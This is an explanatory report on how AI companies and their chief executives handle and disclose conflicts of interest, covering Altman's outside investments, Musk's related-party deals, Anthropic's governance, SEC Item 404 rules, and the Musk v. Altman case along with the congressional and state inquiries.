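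The missing details could determine whether the audit committee learns of a particular investment. If the policy covered only stakes above 5%, Altman would not have to report his Stripe shares, although they are one of his most valuable known holdings. If it covered any holding worth more than $1 million, he would have to report even his small stake in Cerebras. It also matters whether the policy covers investments by a spouse or family office, such as the one in Stoke Space.

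Outsiders also can't see the disclosure forms, so they don't know whether the audit committee has a complete and current list of Altman's investments, including those he has pledged to JPMorgan, or only the ones he considers relevant. A complete list would address much of the former directors' complaint, even if OpenAI never published it.

OpenAI has disclosed a few recusals and approvals one deal at a time, as with Reddit and Software Applications. It has not published a full record of Altman's recusals, including when he withdrew from each deal and what he had already done on it. It is also not public whether the audit committee has ever rejected a transaction. OpenAI turned down the Helion investment, but the published accounts do not show whether the committee stopped it or managers rejected it before the committee had to decide.

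The October 2025 reorganization may have made the tax returns less useful for these questions. The Foundation still files them, but OpenAI Group, which signs the large commercial contracts, does not. The Group must publish a yearly report on its progress toward the mission. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group, wrote in September that the first report was due soon. It also warned that the Foundation might lack the staff and access to oversee the company properly, but acknowledged that much of the relevant information is not public.

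OpenAI Group's stockholders may be able to find out more. The 2025 Delaware law that strengthened section 144 also lists the records that a stockholder with a proper purpose can demand, including board minutes and the questionnaires that directors and officers fill in about their independence. But the company can insist on confidentiality, and private companies often ask investors to give up the right to inspect records.

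A stock offering would require much wider disclosure. Under federal securities rules, OpenAI would have to describe in its prospectus any transactions above $120,000 in which an executive had a material interest, usually going back three years. It would also have to explain how it reviews them, what standards it applies and who is responsible. OpenAI has already submitted a draft confidentially, so it may have written that explanation, but the public will see it only if the offering goes ahead.

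## What do other AI developers and their chief executives disclose?

The public can learn much more about an executive's conflicts once a company lists its shares in the United States. Two developers of frontier models listed in 2026, SpaceX (which owns Elon Musk's xAI) in June and Anthropic (the maker of Claude) in November. OpenAI, which keeps its conflict policy private, may follow as early as 2027, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

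### What a listed company must publish

In a stock offering, OpenAI would have to follow Item 404 of Regulation S-K, a Securities and Exchange Commission rule that requires companies to disclose their transactions over $120,000 in which a "related person" has a material interest. Related persons are directors, executive officers, owners of more than 5% of a class of the company's voting shares, and the immediate families of all these people, including in-laws. For each transaction, the company must name the person, describe the interest and estimate its dollar value. It must also describe its policy for approving such transactions.

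Companies publish this information in the prospectus when they first sell shares, and then every year, usually in the proxy statement they send to shareholders before the annual meeting.

Item 404 exempts an insider's interest that comes only from owning part of the other company, provided all the insiders together own less than 10% of it. The exemption applies even if the insider sits on the other company's board. If OpenAI had been a listed company, its filings would probably have left out Stripe and Cerebras, because Altman's stakes in both are far below 10%, but they would have included Helion.

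A listed company must also report how many of its own shares its directors and top executives own, and how many of those they have pledged as collateral. It does not have to report what else they own. Going public would therefore not force OpenAI to publish the terms of Altman's credit line from JPMorgan, which he secured with shares in start-ups.

Stock exchanges add rules about who reviews conflicts, but they relax some of them for a "controlled company," where one person or group has more than half the votes. Such a company needs neither a majority of independent directors nor independent committees for pay and nominations. Its audit committee must still be entirely independent, as Dastin, Kerber and Wang (2026) explain in *SpaceX IPO Filing Shows Elon Musk Can Retain board Control*. Nasdaq also requires the audit committee, or another independent group of directors, to review related-party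 transactions. SpaceX, Anthropic and Meta are all controlled companies.

A private company does not have to publish any of this, even while it prepares to list. When Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus, it gave neither a share price nor the number of shares it would sell. It published the prospectus on October 26. Companies must do this at least 15 days before they start presenting the offering to investors, and Anthropic waited the minimum 15 days. Its shares began trading on November 19, so outsiders had less than four weeks to study its conflicts before they could buy.

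### What Musk's companies pay each other

Musk runs both Tesla and SpaceX. He also ran xAI, the developer of the Grok models, as a separate company until SpaceX absorbed it in February 2026, according to Electrek (2026). SpaceX went public on June 12 at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. The Standard's *SpaceX IPO gives Musk sweeping power and curbs shareholder rights* reported that he held 42.5% of SpaceX's equity and 83.8% of its votes shortly before the offering. He owned about a fifth of Tesla, counting stock options, according to the company's 2024 proxy statement.

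SpaceX's prospectus gave investors the most detailed account so far of what these companies pay each other. The figures below come from The Irish Times' *SpaceX filing reveals Musk company links ahead of IPO* (2026), except xAI's total, which is from Hindustan Times' *The Secrets Revealed in SpaceX’s IPO Filing*.

| Who paid | Who received the money | What for | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Tesla | Mainly Megapack batteries for data centers, January 2024 to February 2026 | $731 million |
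| SpaceX | Tesla | Cybertrucks, 2025 | $131 million |
| Tesla | X | Advertising, 2025 | $4 million |
| Tesla | SpaceX | Shares, 2026 | $2 billion |
| xAI subsidiaries | Valor Equity Partners | AI equipment leases, January 2025 to February 2026 | $1.7 billion |

The filing also covered shared aircraft, construction work by Musk's Boring Company, and payments to private companies that he owns.

Most of these purchases have an ordinary explanation, since data centers need batteries to smooth out their electricity use and Tesla is a leading supplier. SpaceX's purchase of Cybertrucks is more unusual. Its spending at Tesla rose from $4 million in 2024 to $144 million in 2025, mostly because it bought more than 1,000 of the trucks at the suggested retail price. That price is easy to verify, but a buyer of so many vehicles might have expected a discount.

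Musk owns a larger share of SpaceX than of Tesla, so he would gain if Tesla overpaid SpaceX. If it overpaid by $100 million, he would gain about $42 million through SpaceX and lose about $20 million through Tesla. The same overpayment by SpaceX to Tesla would leave him about $22 million worse off, so he has a reason to keep down the price SpaceX pays.

Tesla's $2 billion investment was therefore the payment that most needed independent review. Tesla agreed to invest in xAI in January 2026, and after the merger it held nearly 19 million SpaceX shares. In a non-binding vote in November 2025, more Tesla shares were voted for investing in xAI than against it, but abstentions kept the proposal short of a majority. Tesla said it invested on the same market terms as other investors in the round. At SpaceX's offering price of $135, those SpaceX shares were worth about $2.5 billion, a gain of roughly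 a quarter in five months. The gain doesn't show whether the price was fair in January.

Future deals could be much bigger. Tesla and SpaceX plan to build a chip factory called Terafab and to work together on an AI project called Macrohard. According to Electrek, SpaceX said both were in "very early stages," with no binding commitments, financial terms or agreement on who would own the intellectual property. Musk runs both companies, so the people negotiating those terms on each side will be working for him.

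### A director who leases chips to the company

The largest related-party obligations in SpaceX's prospectus involve Antonio Gracias, a director since 2010 and the founder of the investment firm Valor Equity Partners. xAI's subsidiaries had agreed to more than $20 billion in equipment leases with Valor, and SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guaranteed the payments.

Fortune (2026) reported that, in some of the leases, an xAI subsidiary sold its AI chips to Valor for cash and then rented them back for its own data centers. If this had counted as a real sale, the financing would not have appeared as debt on SpaceX's balance sheet. But the auditor, PwC, concluded that the subsidiary still effectively controlled the chips, which made Valor a lender with the chips as collateral. SpaceX therefore recorded about $9 billion of debt to a director's firm. Neither Valor nor SpaceX responded to Fortune's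 request for comment.

xAI needed a great many chips quickly, and selling them to an investor and renting them back is a common way to raise money. The question is whether another lender would have charged less. Gracias controls a 4% economic stake in SpaceX through various funds, according to Bloomberg Law's *Gracias’ Valor Stands to Pocket Billions From SpaceX IPO* (2026). If SpaceX paid $100 million too much on the leases, those funds would lose only $4 million as shareholders, while Valor's side of the deal would receive the full $100 million.

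The accounting treatment also shows how a stock market listing can add to a company's internal controls. PwC could insist that investors see the debt, although it had no say over whether xAI should deal with a director's firm.

### Chips and opportunities that moved without a contract

A chief executive who controls several companies can also benefit one at another's expense without any payment between them. In June 2024 CNBC reported, citing internal Nvidia emails, that Musk had told Nvidia to send X and xAI thousands of AI processors reserved for Tesla. CNBC said the change would delay more than $500 million worth of Tesla's processors by months. Musk replied that Tesla had nowhere to turn the chips on and that they would have sat in a warehouse.

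If Musk was right that Tesla couldn't use the chips, Tesla may have lost very little, and X had no good reason to wait for them. But he was choosing between a listed company mostly owned by outsiders and a private one in which he had a much larger stake. A Tesla executive with no stake in xAI could have checked whether the chips would really have sat in a warehouse otherwise, and perhaps asked for something in return for Tesla's place in the queue.

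Later that month, a Cleveland pension fund and two other Tesla stockholders sued Musk and Tesla's directors in Delaware. They claimed that xAI was a business opportunity that belonged to Tesla, and that Musk had moved engineers and chips from Tesla to xAI. They wanted him to hand his xAI stake over to Tesla, much as the court in *Guth v. Loft* made an executive give up his Pepsi-Cola shares.

The claim has some force under the tests Delaware's courts use. Tesla could have afforded to start an AI developer, and Musk had often told investors to think of it as an AI company. In January 2024 he wrote that he would prefer to build AI and robotics products outside Tesla unless he had about 25% of its votes. The plaintiffs could argue that he was bargaining for more control with opportunities that Tesla expected to pursue.

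Musk's best defense is that Tesla and xAI build different things. He has said that xAI's models are far too large to run on the computer in a Tesla car, and that Tesla has no need to license them. He also said that one engineer who moved from Tesla to xAI would otherwise have gone to OpenAI. xAI's founding was public, and Tesla's board could have objected in 2023. Musk would have been much safer if he had first offered the business to Tesla's independent directors and gotten their refusal in writing.

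The merger complicates the remedy because it turned Musk's xAI shares into SpaceX shares. A court that agreed with the plaintiffs would have to work out how much of his SpaceX stake came from xAI.

### Control compared with many small stakes

Altman's many small stakes do not give him control. He can't tell Stripe's managers what to charge OpenAI, so the two companies bargain as they would if he owned nothing. But Musk is in charge of both sides when SpaceX buys batteries from Tesla. If he recused himself, his subordinates at the two companies would negotiate with each other, and all of them would know what he wanted.

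The conflict at Musk's companies is much easier to see than Altman's. Investors in SpaceX know that Musk also runs Tesla, and the prospectus lists what the companies pay each other. OpenAI's directors complained that they did not know what Altman owned. Musk also has a lot of money invested in each company, so he loses along with other stockholders when one of them makes a mistake.

Equal stakes, however, do not remove the conflict. In 2016 Tesla bought SolarCity, a solar installer that Musk chaired and his cousins ran. He owned about 22% of each company, so an overpayment would have cost him about as much as it earned him. But SolarCity was short of cash, and its collapse would have hurt him and his family. Musk and Gracias, who sat on both boards, recused themselves from the vote. A Delaware judge found in 2022 that Musk was still more involved in the deal than a conflicted director should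 be, but ruled in his favor because the price was fair. The state's Supreme Court upheld the decision in 2023.

A far larger deal of the same kind may follow. In October 2026 SpaceX confirmed that a special committee of its board was evaluating a merger with Tesla, and Tesla formed its own committee, according to Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger*. Musk had called a merger a "good idea." If the terms shifted $10 billion of value from Tesla's stockholders to SpaceX's, he would gain about $4.2 billion on his SpaceX stake and lose about $2 billion on his Tesla stake.

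Musk's pay gives him another reason to favor a deal. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla (TSLA) proxy shows a board getting ready for a SpaceX merger*, reported that some of his stock awards would pay out quickly if the companies merged. Lambert also noted that the chair of Tesla's pay committee sits on SpaceX's board. That director, Ira Ehrenpreis, joined in February and would be a poor choice for either special committee because he owes a duty to both the buyer and the seller.

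### Who could object at SpaceX?

SpaceX's stockholders have few ways to stop a deal that Musk wants. According to SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), his ten-vote shares let him elect a majority of the board, and the company intends to use some of the exemptions for controlled companies. This is unusual for a large listed company. Dastin and colleagues cite a 2024 study by the National Association of Corporate Directors, which found that insiders held most board seats at only 3% to 4% of Russell 3000 companies.

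SpaceX also requires arbitration of shareholder disputes, so a stockholder who thinks the company overpaid Valor may not be able to sue in court. Arbitration usually takes place in private, which also limits what the public can learn. The list of Altman's holdings, for example, came out in open court. SpaceX did not respond when Reuters asked about these restrictions. David Larcker, a Stanford professor who studies corporate governance, told Reuters that controlled-company status could give SpaceX more flexibility over pay and seemed to ease some of Tesla's legal problems.

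SpaceX could also build loyalty through its share offering. Tully (2026) reported that the company reserved 5% of the shares for buyers who might include business contacts and the friends and families of its executives. The offering was $75 billion, so they could buy up to $3.75 billion of stock. The shares rose 19% on the first day, which could have earned these buyers about $700 million together. Companies often reserve shares like this, and the buyers took the risk that the price would fall. But a supplier or director who is invited to buy may hope for another invitation, like the director with the start-up investment in the earlier example.

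Musk's business interests now extend to a competitor as well. Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto* reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for three years for computing power at SpaceX's Colossus data center in Tennessee. That is $45 billion in total. SpaceX must now decide how much computing capacity to sell to Anthropic and how much to keep for Grok. This is a normal business decision in which Musk has the same interest as any other SpaceX stockholder.

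### Anthropic

Unlike Altman, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, holds a large stake in the company he runs. He and his six co-founders together own about 10% of Anthropic, worth nearly $150 billion at the offering price of $83 a share, according to a Reuters calculation in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Split equally, that would be about $21 billion each. Astera's Russian-language article *Сооснователи Anthropic планируют продать часть акций при выходе на биржу* puts the seven founders' combined stake at 22%, but it counts only Class A shares, which leaves out the stock held by Amazon and Google.

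Anthropic also pays Amodei far more than OpenAI has paid Altman. His 2025 package was worth $17.96 million, mostly in stock and options, and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, received $16.41 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Each package included $1.15 million from a share buyback, and Dario Amodei's also included $2.75 million for personal security.

If Anthropic overpaid a supplier by $100 million, Amodei would lose about $1.4 million through his shares. He would gain more than he lost if he owned more than 1.4% of the supplier, so his other holdings matter. Item 404 would reveal a large stake in a company that had sold something to Anthropic, but not a 5% stake in such a company, or an investment in a start-up that might become a supplier next year.

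The listing could also lead the founders to invest more elsewhere. Each planned to sell about 3.3 million shares in the offering, worth roughly $275 million at the final price. They must keep most of their remaining stock for up to a year but can invest the cash wherever they like. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, the founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. This greatly reduces what they personally gain from a higher share price, but giving shares away does not always mean giving up the votes. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities.

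Family ties are easier to find than investments. Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, joined Anthropic's staff in 2025. He is a related person under Item 404 because he is married to one executive and the brother-in-law of another, so Anthropic must disclose his pay if it exceeds $120,000.

Anthropic's most unusual safeguard is its Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company intends the trustees to be independent and "financially disinterested." They own a class of stock that has no economic value but lets them elect four of the seven directors. The founders jointly control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

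Anthropic's directors approve contracts, and its trustees do not. But the trustees choose four of the seven directors, so the founders could not simply fill the board with their friends. Suppose Anthropic wanted to buy from a company in which Dario Amodei owned a large stake. Neither he nor his sister would count as disinterested under Delaware law, so three of the other five directors would have to approve the deal.

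This protection has limits. Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, sits on the board's nominating and governance committee, which Anthropic can allow only because it is a controlled company, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). She therefore has a say in choosing directors who may have to review his conflicts. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic declined to comment on its governance when Reuters asked.

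Some of Anthropic's biggest conflicts involve its investors. It has committed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services and $110 billion on Amazon's, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted by thezvi. The Tech Portal reported in *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) that each company's stake in Anthropic was worth more than $100 billion at the offering price. Google also competes with Anthropic, and Rijo reported that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets.

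Item 404 may not cover these contracts, because its 5% threshold for investors applies to voting shares and Anthropic gives its strategic partners mainly non-voting stock. Investors learned about the cloud commitments anyway, because Anthropic had to describe its large financial obligations. These arrangements can influence Anthropic's decisions even if no executive owns part of Google or Amazon, and a register of personal holdings would not reveal them.

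### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, so it publishes no proxy statement of its own. Alphabet's filings cover its directors and executive officers, and have not included Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, among them. Outsiders therefore learn less about his finances than about Amodei's, although he works for a publicly traded company.

Hassabis also runs Isomorphic Labs, an Alphabet company that uses AI to design drugs, which could create a conflict. In 2025 Isomorphic raised $600 million in a round led by Thrive Capital, which later led a round for Helion. Now that Isomorphic has outside investors, a favor from DeepMind could move some of Alphabet's money to them, whereas any such money stayed within the group when Alphabet owned all of Isomorphic. Hassabis's personal gain would depend on whether he owns Isomorphic shares.

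Unlike OpenAI, Google publishes the conflict rules that apply to its staff. Under its code of conduct, employees should avoid investing in competitors or business partners if the investment might lead them, or appear to lead them, to harm Google. They should consider how much influence they have over Google's dealings with the other company. Under this test, a chief executive who owned a third of a supplier would have a much more serious conflict than an engineer with the same stake.

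Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has most of his wealth in Meta stock and controls a majority of the votes. But Meta has kept a majority of independent directors, according to Dastin and colleagues. In its proxy statements, Meta describes how the board's audit committee reviews related-party transactions, and has disclosed that it pays to use an aircraft Zuckerberg owns through a company.

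The head of Meta's AI work, Alexandr Wang, has a closer connection to a supplier. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which already prepared training data for Meta and other AI developers. Meta also hired Wang, who was Scale's chief executive, had owned a large stake in the company and stayed on its board. The press reported the deal, but Item 404 covers Wang's later dealings with Scale only if he counts as an executive officer of Meta. The rule is therefore weaker for AI companies inside larger groups, where the person who chooses the data and chips may rank just below the people it covers.

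### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of some of the best-known open models, is private and has no US listing, so none of these rules apply to it. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also co-founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses AI to trade and funded DeepSeek's early work.

A hedge fund creates a different conflict from a stake in a supplier, because it can profit from information. In January 2025 Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day after investors noticed DeepSeek's cheap and capable models. Any fund able to bet against Nvidia could have profited from knowing about the release in advance. High-Flyer mainly trades Chinese shares, so it may have had no position in Nvidia. But future models could also move Chinese shares, and a rule that stopped the fund from trading on DeepSeek's plans would protect other investors in those shares.

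### How the companies compare

Musk's companies disclose the most about deals between an executive's businesses, partly because they have the most to disclose. In the table, a dash means unknown, not none.

| Company and executive | Main source of wealth | Known outside holdings | Is the conflict policy public? | Reported recusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Sam Altman | Investments outside OpenAI | Helion, Stripe, Retro and hundreds of others | No, only an outline | Several, including Helion |
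| SpaceX (owner of xAI): Elon Musk | SpaceX and Tesla stock | Tesla, the Boring Company and other private companies | SpaceX must describe it in its filings | Tesla's vote on SolarCity in 2016 |
| Anthropic: Dario Amodei | Anthropic stock | – | Anthropic must describe it in its filings | – |
| Google DeepMind: Demis Hassabis | – | – | Yes, Google's code of conduct | – |
| Meta: Mark Zuckerberg | Meta stock | Investments through the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative | Yes, Meta describes it in its proxy statement | – |
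| DeepSeek: Liang Wenfeng | High-Flyer and DeepSeek | High-Flyer | – | – |

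## What have courts, Congress and regulators done about it?

No court or regulator has decided whether Altman put his own investments ahead of OpenAI's interests. A federal judge dismissed Musk's lawsuit because he filed it too late. The House committee and state officials who took up the issue in May 2026 asked for information. The most specific obligations date from October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated the terms on which OpenAI could reorganize.

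### Musk v. Altman

Musk sued in 2024, mainly over OpenAI's change from a charity into a business. Musk, who had given the nonprofit $38 million, argued that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves at its expense. He wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a full return to nonprofit status. OpenAI replied that Musk had known about the for-profit plan, supported it and asked for sole control, according to Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman's Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI's IPO*.

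Altman's investments were a smaller part of the case. Musk also alleged that Altman engaged in self-dealing by directing OpenAI to pursue deals with companies he had a stake in, such as Helion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI's Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts* (2026). This allegation was probably useful to Musk because Altman owns no OpenAI stock. Musk could point to Brockman's stake of nearly $30 billion as a personal gain from the for-profit company, but he had to look at Altman's outside investments to show that Altman had gained. Altman denied the claims and said he had recused himself. Taylor testified that Altman had been "proactive and transparent" about his involvement in those companies.

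On May 18, 2026, a nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had missed the deadline for suing OpenAI. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed his claims, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reports that the jurors found any harm to Musk came before the cutoff dates for his three counts, which were August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021.

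The court therefore made no finding on whether Altman engaged in self-dealing. Each side has claimed more than the verdict supports. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt said the verdict confirmed that the lawsuit was an attempt to sabotage a competitor, but the jury decided only that Musk had sued too late. Musk correctly said that the court never ruled on the merits, but he also wrote that there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves, which the court did not decide.

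The ruling also leaves largely open whether someone else could sue over a particular deal. OpenAI signed its contracts with Reddit and Helion in 2024 and announced the Cerebras deal in 2026, well after the cutoff dates. The jury's finding concerned OpenAI's shift to a for-profit structure, which Musk knew or should have known about years before he sued, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026). If OpenAI overpaid a supplier last year, a lawsuit over that contract would not be late for the same reason. But Musk might be the wrong person to bring it, because the loss would fall on OpenAI and its owners. The company, a stockholder acting on its behalf or an attorney general protecting the charity would have a stronger claim to sue.

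Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. His company xAI already has an appeal there against OpenAI, but that case concerns data-center trade secrets rather than Altman's investments. If the court agreed that Musk had sued in time, he would probably win only a chance to argue the merits.

### The House Oversight Committee

James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman on May 8, during the trial. He said the committee was investigating whether nonprofits' investments in start-ups "are used to artificially inflate valuations." The concern is that a charity's executive could use donated money to buy shares in a company he partly owns, at a price that makes his own shares look more valuable. Comer said the results could lead to new legislation on conflicts of interest and audits.

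This theory fits OpenAI only partly. The $500 million investment in Helion that Altman reportedly proposed would have raised the value of his shares in this way, but OpenAI refused to make it. The money would also have come mostly from OpenAI's investors and customers, since donors gave the nonprofit only a tiny fraction of what the business has raised. The nonprofit could still lose from a bad investment because it owns part of the business. With the 26% stake it held after the reorganization, it would bear about $26 million of a $100 million overpayment.

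Comer asked for two things by May 22:

- a briefing from OpenAI's chief legal officer, or another official who oversees the audit committee, on how the company identifies and prevents conflicts
- all documents and communications since 2015 about the audit committee, and all current and past conflict of interest policies for directors and officers

The old policies would be especially useful because the committee could compare the versions from before and after March 2024. It could see what OpenAI changed when it said it had strengthened its rules, and whether the rules allowed Altman to propose a deal from which he was recused.

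However, the request is poorly suited to testing Comer's theory. To judge whether $35 billion was an inflated price for Helion, his committee would need to know who suggested that figure and what OpenAI's staff thought of it. Comer did not ask for documents about the proposal itself, so he would get them only if the audit committee had discussed it.

OpenAI did not immediately respond when the Los Angeles Times asked about the letter, and it is unclear from the public record whether the company later gave the briefing or handed over the documents. OpenAI could decline Comer's request unless the committee followed it with a subpoena. The current Congress ends in January 2027, and the next one would have to decide whether to continue the inquiry.

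### The letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission

Four days after Comer's letter, ten Republican attorneys general, led by Austin Knudsen of Montana, asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to examine OpenAI's filings closely before the company sold shares to the public. The others represent Alabama, Arkansas, Florida, Idaho, Iowa, Louisiana, Nebraska, Oklahoma and West Virginia. The group wrote that Altman had "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest." The Montana Attorney General's *Attorney General Knudsen asks SEC to strictly scrutinize OpenAI's filings* attributes the evidence to published reports, so the letter is not an independent investigation.

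The attorneys general also argued that Altman's finances have "only limited alignment" with OpenAI's performance because he has no direct equity, a choice he now regrets.

The coalition of attorneys general asked for four kinds of disclosure, listed in Legal Newsline's *McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*. Some of these go well beyond what Item 404, the SEC's rule on related-party transactions, normally requires.

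| What the attorneys general want OpenAI to disclose | Do the usual rules require it? |
|---|---|
| All of Altman's investments, direct or indirect, in companies that do business with OpenAI or may do so | Partly. Item 404 covers transactions, with an exemption for many stakes below 10% |
| Every deal he asked OpenAI to join that would benefit a company he had invested in, and how the board reviewed it | Partly. Item 404 covers completed and pending deals, but generally not rejected ones |
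| Why the board removed him in 2023, what it found about his candor and outside investments, and what OpenAI has done since | Not specifically, though OpenAI could not leave out facts if that made its other statements misleading |
| How OpenAI will manage and disclose his conflicts after it lists | Partly. OpenAI must describe its policy for reviewing related-party transactions |

The request about deals that Altman asked OpenAI to join could add the most to the public record. The Journal's account of the $500 million Helion proposal came from unnamed sources. If the SEC persuaded OpenAI to describe the proposal in a prospectus, investors could sue the company and its directors over a false description.

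The attorneys general made a weaker argument about pensions. They said state pension funds would probably be "forced buyers" of OpenAI's stock once it was part of pooled investments, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026). A fund that tracks a stock index has to buy the companies in it, and OpenAI is large enough to join the main indexes quickly. Such a fund can't avoid the stock because of Altman's investments, so disclosing them protects it only indirectly. Other investors might pay less for the shares if they knew about a serious conflict, which would lower the price the fund paid. The fund could also vote against directors who tolerated the conflict.

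The SEC declined to comment, according to The Indian Express. The attorneys general wrote that the SEC "must not permit that apparent misconduct to persist" after a listing, but its staff review a prospectus mainly for completeness and accuracy. They could not normally stop the offering just because they disapproved of a conflict that OpenAI had fully described. The SEC usually publishes its staff's questions and the company's answers some weeks after an offering goes ahead, so the public may eventually learn whether the staff asked about Altman.

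A larger group of attorneys general, from 42 states, is investigating OpenAI over a different matter, user safety and data. New York served the company with a subpoena as part of the inquiry in June 2026. The inquiry covers advertising, health data and the treatment of minors and older people, among other subjects (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). OpenAI said it would respond "constructively" and already had measures to protect its users (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*). None of the published subjects concerns Altman's investments, so the number of states involved is not evidence of wider concern about his conflicts.

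### The interests of the people complaining

Many of Altman's accusers have something to gain from OpenAI's troubles. Musk controls SpaceX, which owns a competing AI developer. Comer supported Musk's work at the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort, in 2025. According to the article in the Hindustan Times, critics of Musk told the Journal's reporters that he and other rivals were trying to turn regulators and the public against OpenAI so they could keep up with it.

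The party politics are complicated because Musk and Altman are both allies of President Trump and have generally supported Republican efforts to write AI rules the industry likes. The attorneys general also have an ordinary reason to care about OpenAI's stock, because their states' pension funds may end up owning it.

The accusers' interests are a good reason to distrust their choice of words. "Self-dealing" suggests that Altman has broken a duty, but no court has found that he did. A political motive could also affect which companies officials investigate, but it does not change verifiable facts, such as Altman's own testimony about Helion. Some of the directors who fired him in 2023 were worried about his investments months before Musk sued.

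### What California and Delaware required

The Democratic attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, had dealt with conflicts of interest at OpenAI before the Republican letters. They could ask for more than information because OpenAI wanted them to agree not to oppose its reorganization. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general also represents a charity's beneficiaries under state law, and that OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity."

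OpenAI accepted several terms on conflicts and independence in its memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025):

- OpenAI must have "robust" governance guidelines and conflict of interest policies.
- A majority of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent. They cannot work for the company or have a relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment.
- The Group must have an audit and risk committee, a compensation committee, and a nominating and governance committee, each made up entirely of independent directors.
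- Directors who sit on both the Foundation's and the Group's boards must take yearly training on their duties, to ensure that those duties "are to the mission, not to private or other interests."

Delaware's announcement doesn't mention any of these terms on policies and independent directors, but its full agreement contains them, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

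The definition of independence improves on the test Altman described in 2024, which was whether a director owned OpenAI equity. Under the new definition, a director with no OpenAI shares could still fail because of investments in Altman's other companies. The rule on committees also keeps Altman off the audit committee, which oversees conflicts.

But the Group's own board decides who is independent. *Not For Private Gain* raised the concern that the board would read the standard too narrowly, and that some of the directors OpenAI already called independent had ties to it through other businesses. When OpenAI reorganized, it listed Taylor and D'Angelo as independent directors of the nonprofit, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*. Each runs a company that uses OpenAI's models. The board may have had good reasons for considering them independent, but it did not have to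 publish those reasons.

The agreement also leaves the conflict policy almost entirely to OpenAI. It does not define "robust," require OpenAI to publish the policy or say when an executive must withdraw from a decision. It also does not require Altman to sell any of his investments. OpenAI could comply with a policy that let him propose a contract with Helion, as long as it could defend the policy as robust.

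Suppose OpenAI prepared a large new contract with Helion. OpenAI's agreement with California requires at least 21 days' notice of a change of control or a change to OpenAI's mission, but not of a deal with one of the chief executive's companies. Bonta's office could still ask about the contract, because the Group's senior staff must be available to meet with it every quarter. If the office thought OpenAI had broken the agreement, it could go to court in San Francisco. The agreement also depends on the information OpenAI provided during the review, so OpenAI would weaken its protection if it had withheld something important about Altman's interests.

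Another term, which applies only to safety and security decisions, requires the Group's directors to consider the mission alone, and not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest." Read literally, this forbids directors from considering their own outside investments. But the rule concerns a director's reasons, which the other directors would have trouble proving.

### What a stock market listing would add

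OpenAI filed a draft prospectus confidentially in June 2026, and analysts had expected it to go public as early as that year. Altman has since said the company will not race toward a listing until it can "make confident safety decisions," according to Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy*. The delay keeps his investments private, though there is no evidence that this was his reason for it.

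A public prospectus would include the disclosures that Item 404 requires. It would also name the directors the board considers independent and describe the kinds of relationships the board weighed in deciding that. Investors could then see whether the board had considered Taylor's and D'Angelo's companies, and the state agreements do not require OpenAI to reveal this. Buyers of the shares could sue the company and its directors over a materially false statement in the prospectus, so the company's lawyers would check any claim about a recusal much more carefully than they would check a comment to a reporter.

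The delay could also remove some older deals from the prospectus. Item 404 generally covers the last three completed fiscal years and the current year to date. If OpenAI's fiscal year matches the calendar year, a prospectus published in 2026 would have covered transactions since January 2023, while one published in 2027 would start with January 2024 and one published in 2028 with January 2025. By then OpenAI might be able to omit its first agreement with Helion, unless the companies were still operating under it. The much larger power deal from 2026 would stay within the period for several more years.

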